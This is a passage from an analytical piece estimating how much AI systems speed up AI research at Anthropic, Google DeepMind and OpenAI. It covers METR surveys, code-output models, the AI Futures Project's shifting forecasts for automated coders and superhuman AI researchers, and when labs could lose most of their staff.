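METR was similarly critical in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

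A METR survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers, published in May 2026, asked separately about speed and value. The median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if AI helps most with work that people wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Cutting an analysis from a day to an hour is a large gain in speed, but it adds little value if the analysis was hardly worth doing. Participants estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

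One reason for doubt is METR's experiment with open-source developers in early 2025. METR randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. Some of the slowdown came from inexperience with AI tools, which hardly applies to Anthropic's staff in late 2026.

METR then ran a newer experiment but warned in February 2026 that its results were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If, for example, half of developers are three times as fast with AI and refuse, while the rest are 1.1 times as fast and join, the experiment will find a speedup of 1.1 times. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The AI Futures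 Project cites a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times from METR's work, which METR considered too low for these reasons. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

So the self-reports are probably too high and the experimental results too low.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Code output avoids some of these problems because a lab can count it. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated what the increase might mean for research.

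His simplest formula is

*U* = *M*^β,

where *M* is the increase in code output, β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is serial uplift. If that share was half and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. Kwa also tried harder and easier substitution, using the elasticity σ between coding and other work. For each value he calculated how much faster AI must have made an hour of coding to produce eight times the code:

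| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped coding up enormously for output to have risen eightfold, and this frees a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel by coincidence, because 8 is close to e².

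The same calculation limits how much other work can slow coding. If other work were a strict bottleneck and researchers wrote only useful code, those who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output, so an eightfold rise would be impossible.

That is a big proviso, and Kwa gives several reasons why researchers might write code that adds little. AI may write longer code for the same task. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and so gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. People may also build tools they hardly need, or write code because it has become fun.

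Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and later rose to 5.8 and then 8 times. His central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush gives more weight to the objections and says that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only about 1.6.

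Kwa's estimate is hard to reconcile with Cotra's. In the simplest formula, an uplift of 10 with eight times the code would require AI to make researchers about 12 times as productive at everything except coding. AI improved between the second quarter and October, and code output probably kept rising, which would narrow the gap. Still, if the uplift is 10, AI must already be helping researchers think, plan and interpret results much faster. If the uplift is lower, either AI caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR believes, or research responds more to labour than Cotra assumed.

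### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more compute and organisational investment.

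A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

Both statements could be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI could be supplying the increase. AI would then matter a great deal to Google DeepMind's progress without accelerating it. Alternatively, AI's contribution may have grown quickly during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu's claim may have been looser than the one in the October report. The contrast with Anthropic is also hard to interpret, because each lab measures progress with its own index and against its own past.

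The 88% could mean that people do essential work on almost every change, or that they write a one-line instruction and approve the result. In the second case, a tenth of the staff might be able to handle all the changes.

OpenAI's September 2026 account of its automation mainly describes how much its researchers use AI. It reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but we can't tell how much this speeds up research without knowing what an agent-workday is worth. If it were worth as much as a human workday, OpenAI would have a parallel uplift of 4.1 and, by the square-root rule, a serial uplift of about 2. With Redwood's figures, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast as without AI. If an agent-workday were worth a tenth as much, the speedup would be only about 5%. People often had to step in on the agents' longer tasks, so it is doubtful that a day of work an agent does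 alone is worth as much as a human workday.

### Why none of these figures gives the effect of losing staff

METR compared Anthropic with itself a year or two earlier, fully staffed both times. The surveys asked people how much AI helps them, and the experiments had developers work without AI. None of these studies tested how a lab would do without its staff, so two labs could produce the same measurements even if a walkout would slow one much more than the other.

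In a lab that fits Cotra's calculation, overall progress is twice its old rate, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and the serial uplift is 10. If nine in ten of its researchers left and AI could do none of the work that people still do, algorithmic progress would fall by about 44%, because the square-root rule reduces Cotra's labour exponent of 0.5 to 0.25 for headcount. Bigger training runs would continue, so overall progress would drop from 2 times the old rate to about 1.3 times. If AI could replace people on any task, overall progress would stay within 1% of its rate before they left.

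METR offers some evidence about which case is closer to the truth. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that could mean such contributions are coming soon, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. So in October 2026, Anthropic probably still needed people for its most important work. But the published evidence doesn't show how many it needed, and if a tenth of them could have directed the AI nearly as well as the full staff, losing the rest would have slowed research only slightly.

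## How far the forecast dates move when assumptions change

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. Within a week, every forecaster who signed the AI Futures Project's next update thought the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Their forecast dates had been moving earlier all year, and modest changes to a few assumptions can still shift them by years. The date when a lab could lose nine in ten of its researchers is even less certain, because it also depends on whether AI can take over the work people still do.

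### How the dates changed between December 2025 and November 2026

The forecasters take the AI Futures Model's output and adjust it for things they think it leaves out. These are their medians for the Automated Coder (AC) and SAR:

| Update | AC, Kokotajlo | AC, Lifland | AC, Halstead | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | – |
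| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | Around the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | – | – | – | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

The earlier updates focused on the Automated Coder (AC) and on AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks (TED-AI), while the November update focused on SAR. A SAR must also be an AC, so anyone who thinks SAR will probably arrive by the end of 2027 must also think AC will probably arrive by then.

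The change in April came from new evidence about AI coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon tests and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. If the trend is steady, the lower requirement is reached log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings sooner, which accounts for about six of the roughly eighteen months by which his date moved.

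In August the group added its uplift and revenue methods, and the medians moved another six to eight months earlier. The group also clarified that its dates would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The older documents had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and similar delays, but some of the forecasters had not been allowing for them. Part of the August shift may therefore come from this clarification rather than from new evidence.

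The August ranges show where the forecasters disagree. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates by which each of them put the chance of an Automated Coder at 10% and at 90%:

| Forecaster | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | October 2070 |

They nearly agreed on how soon it could happen, but were 40 years apart on how long it might take.

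### Why time horizons give such different dates

Until August the AC forecasts relied on METR's time horizons, and two choices mattered a great deal: how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether each doubling gets easier or harder. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each one takes *g* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

*d* × (1 − *g*ⁿ) / (1 − *g*)

months, or simply *n* × *d* if *g* is 1. Suppose AI starts with a horizon of two hours and the first doubling takes four months. A working year is about ten doublings away, and three working years about 11.6.

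| Each doubling takes | Time to a one-year horizon | Time to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 28 months |
| The same time as the last | 40 months | 46 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 64 months | 81 months |

The AI Futures Model measures the difficulty of each doubling of time horizon in effective compute rather than months, but the effect is similar. In Kwa's note for METR, changing this parameter could move AC from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that nobody can estimate it precisely because time horizon is too poorly defined, and he expects even rough estimates of uplift to give much narrower ranges.

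Kokotajlo ran a similar check on his own December forecast. With a plain exponential trend and his other settings unchanged, the AI Futures Project's model gave an Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than with his preferred curve. With the faster four-month doubling time of recent models, the plain exponential gave 2030. He thought the fast trend would probably slow within a year or two, because labs had sped up progress by scaling reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and couldn't keep scaling it at that rate. By April, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and he adopted the four-month figure.

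A more basic objection is that time horizons on test tasks may be a poor guide to performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was 133 times Naam's central estimate for real tasks at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google. He also found that the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October.

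A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each, but AC won't necessarily arrive 28 months later, because Kokotajlo's one-year requirement refers to METR's fairly tidy tasks and so already includes some allowance for messier work. But if the gap keeps widening, that allowance is too small. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two, and some of the tasks that staff gave to AI may have been impossible. His criticism also counts more against the dates from before August than against the later ones, since most methods in November's update don't use time horizons.

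### Extrapolating coding uplift

The uplift method needs only three numbers: today's coding uplift *U*₀, the uplift at the Automated Coder *U*_AC, and the time *T* that uplift minus 1 takes to double. The time until AC is then

*t* = *T* × log₂((*U*_AC − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)).

With Kokotajlo's estimates for August 2026, this is 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one or two of the numbers gives the following dates:

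| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 20 | June 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 100 | May 2029 |

The starting values of 4, from Anthropic's staff survey, and 1.04, from METR's experiment with developers, are close to the extremes of the evidence. Even that difference moves the date by only about two and a half years. Raising the uplift required for AC from 20 to 100 adds only a year.

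All these dates assume that the doubling continues, and the evidence for how fast it happens is weak. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew 12-fold, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

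Subtracting 1 from the uplift makes the method very sensitive to early figures. If the true uplift at the start of those seven months had been 1.5, the raw doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of two. If there was almost no real uplift at the start and staff overestimated it, we couldn't calculate a sensible doubling time from the surveys.

Kokotajlo's actual median in August was six months earlier than the simple method's result. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches complete coding automation, and AI's help with research brings better models sooner.

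### Why SAR moved to 2027

The forecasters moved their SAR date earlier, largely because they inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment. Even Kokotajlo's August model had assigned that speedup less than a 4% chance.

That speedup was also ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project reconstructed the scenario's rough trajectory and found that it reached 1.7 around April 2027, five months later, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. 凤凰网 also reports that the project distinguished the 1.9-fold rise in benchmark progress, which a published curve supports, from the 1.7 and METR's 80% guess, which have much less public evidence behind them.

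The November update estimated SAR's arrival in several ways:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the parameters |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI can automate | Late 2027 |
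| Extrapolation of how much research uplift each extra point of benchmark progress brings | July or December 2027, depending on AI's past contribution |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027, if AI can speed up its own progress without extra compute |
| Exponential extrapolation of labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues also ran the first method with a second condition, a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, and SAR came later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, since the part above 1 grows 3.5-fold, but most simulations that matched the 1.7 were growing even faster, and the second condition removed many of them.

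The extrapolation of research taste depends less on the model's feedback loops and heavily on the recent pace of progress. In a rough calculation using the model's December 2025 settings, an AI needs about 190 times as much effective compute to go from a median researcher's taste to a top researcher's. At the growth rates Kwa assumed for early 2026, that gain would take about two years. At 1.9 times that pace, it would take 13 months, so an AI with median taste in September 2026 would reach the top researcher's level around October 2027. If its taste in September 2026 were only half the median researcher's, it would reach that level around May 2028.

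Most of the methods give 2027, but they aren't independent. Nearly all of them start from Anthropic's own measurements or from METR's reading of them, so if that reading is wrong, most of the dates are wrong too. The method that relies on staff reports gives the latest date, even though staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The forecasters think a plain exponential may make that date too late, because it leaves out any further speedup from automation.

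Davidson is also less confident than his place in the table suggests. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls METR's findings strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. The findings count against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute will eventually cap the speedup at several times today's pace, and the findings don't test this. His toy model gives superintelligence in about a year only if compute doesn't hold progress back in either way, and he thinks the question could still go either way.

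The forecasters don't yet know why their August model was so far off. They looked at different parameter values and at changes to the model itself, but reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations is that coding help from AI close to being an Automated Coder (AC) speeds up research more than the model implied. That wouldn't necessarily mean an earlier date for AC, whereas AC should arrive sooner if AI is further along than the model implied.

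All the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This is a large assumption, since Lifland and colleagues themselves call for a pause or substantial slowdown. They think companies aren't on track to make a SAR safe. If governments or labs followed that advice, a SAR might not arrive in 2027 even if the technical forecast was right.

### Replies to the November update

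Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but not its size. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He points out that past data are noisy and that, on an exponential trend, a small change in acceleration can move a date a long way. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued the sceptical side against Greenblatt, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

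The most detailed criticism comes from Tadepalli (2026), who initially endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that experiment compute may explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI does. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using Redwood's model, he calculates that doubling the usual growth of experiment compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any additional help from AI.

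Tadepalli also doubts that AI's labour uplift can be as high as the acceleration seems to require. He had earlier used a serial uplift of 7. Under the square-root rule, that is equivalent to a parallel uplift of 49, which implies that a lab would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up AI. Redwood's exponents imply that it would also rather lose 91% of its experiment compute. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree with both implications.

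This is a good test of whether people believe the multiples they report. But like the AC and SAR milestones, it compares having AI with having staff, so it doesn't show what would happen if the staff walked out.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. If 60% of the people with the newer AI do as much as everyone with the older one, the parallel uplift is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and the serial uplift is about 1.3. They would alternatively give up 30% of their team's compute, which implies nearly the same serial uplift. Both answers measure only the gain over GPT-5.2, so they understate AI's total effect. They also come from a different company.

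A lower uplift today may make the forecast date only slightly later. If OpenAI's parallel figure of 1.7 also held for coding in autumn 2026, Kokotajlo's formula would give an Automated Coder in about autumn 2028, only a few months later than with his own starting value. To argue for a date in the 2030s, sceptics need to show that uplift is both low and growing slowly.

Tadepalli's evidence from Google DeepMind is more relevant to growth. The company's latest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks, even though many people, including him, believed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models. If AI's help with research already determined which lab was ahead, Google DeepMind should have found it hard to catch up. He concedes that it may still be behind internally. His other main objection is that AI may master AI research without mastering everything else. This applies to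 TED-AI and superintelligence but hardly affects the date of SAR.

### What the dates imply about losing staff

None of these forecasters has published a date for when losing nine in ten researchers would slow a lab by less than 10%, so the dates below are calculated from their figures. The dates depend mostly on how far AI can replace people at the work people still do.

The first case is a lab where AI can do any research task, so human and AI labour add up. With a labour exponent of 0.3, nine in ten researchers become marginal once parallel uplift passes about 3. If uplift across all research matched Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2 and kept growing at his rate, it would reach that level in about January 2027. If it started at 1.2, the top of METR's experimental range, it would get there in about January 2028.

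The November figures imply that parallel uplift had already passed 3 around June 2026. With Redwood's exponents, the speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 implies an uplift of about 2.6, and the speedup of 1.7 in November implies about 14. But according to METR, Anthropic's AI still couldn't handle the most important parts of model training alone in October, so June 2026 is better read as the earliest conceivable date than as a likely one.

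In the AI Futures Model, AI can only partly replace people when the Automated Coder (AC) arrives, and it improves from there. At the less favourable of the two labs, AI is still bad at a tenth of coding tasks at that milestone. Under Kokotajlo's December settings, nine in ten coders at that lab become marginal within about half a year of AC. The whole lab passes the threshold at that point if the tenth of researchers who stay can choose all the experiments as well as the full staff did. Counting from Kokotajlo's August median for AC, that would be around spring 2028.

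If a random tenth of the human staff stay and AI chooses the rest of the experiments, AI also needs good research taste. With coding as automated as it would be half a year after AC, the total loss falls just below 10% once AI's taste reaches 1.4, compared with 1 for the median researcher. A score of 1.4 is better than about four in five researchers, while SAR requires AI to match the best in a thousand. Going from 1 to 1.4 would take about three to six months at the growth rates used above. If AI still has only median taste half a year after AC, as in Kokotajlo's December settings, the threshold is reached in the second half of 2028, a little before his August median for SAR.

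Using Lifland's August median for AC would move both dates about two years later. Using the November forecasts would move them to 2027 or the first half of 2028. If the people who left included the few exceptional ones a lab relies on to set its direction, the lab would have to wait longer, perhaps until SAR.

In Kwa's model, AI can't replace people at all on the last few tasks, so none of his dates, including 2032 for 99% automation, can serve as the date when human staff become marginal.

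| How far AI can replace people | Nine in ten become marginal, August figures (Kokotajlo) | Nine in ten become marginal, November figures |
|---|---|---|
| On any task | January 2027 | About June 2026 |
| Partly, and improving after AC | Spring to late 2028 | 2027 or the first half of 2028 |
| Not at all on the last few tasks | Never | Never |

Under partial replacement, human staff may also never become marginal if AI can do only half of the work people still do and gets no better at it. The middle row depends on AI continuing to improve at exactly the tasks it now does worst, which is the assumption with the least evidence.

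A deliberate slowdown could delay the dates in the middle row by years, but it would not affect a threshold that a lab had already passed or would never reach.
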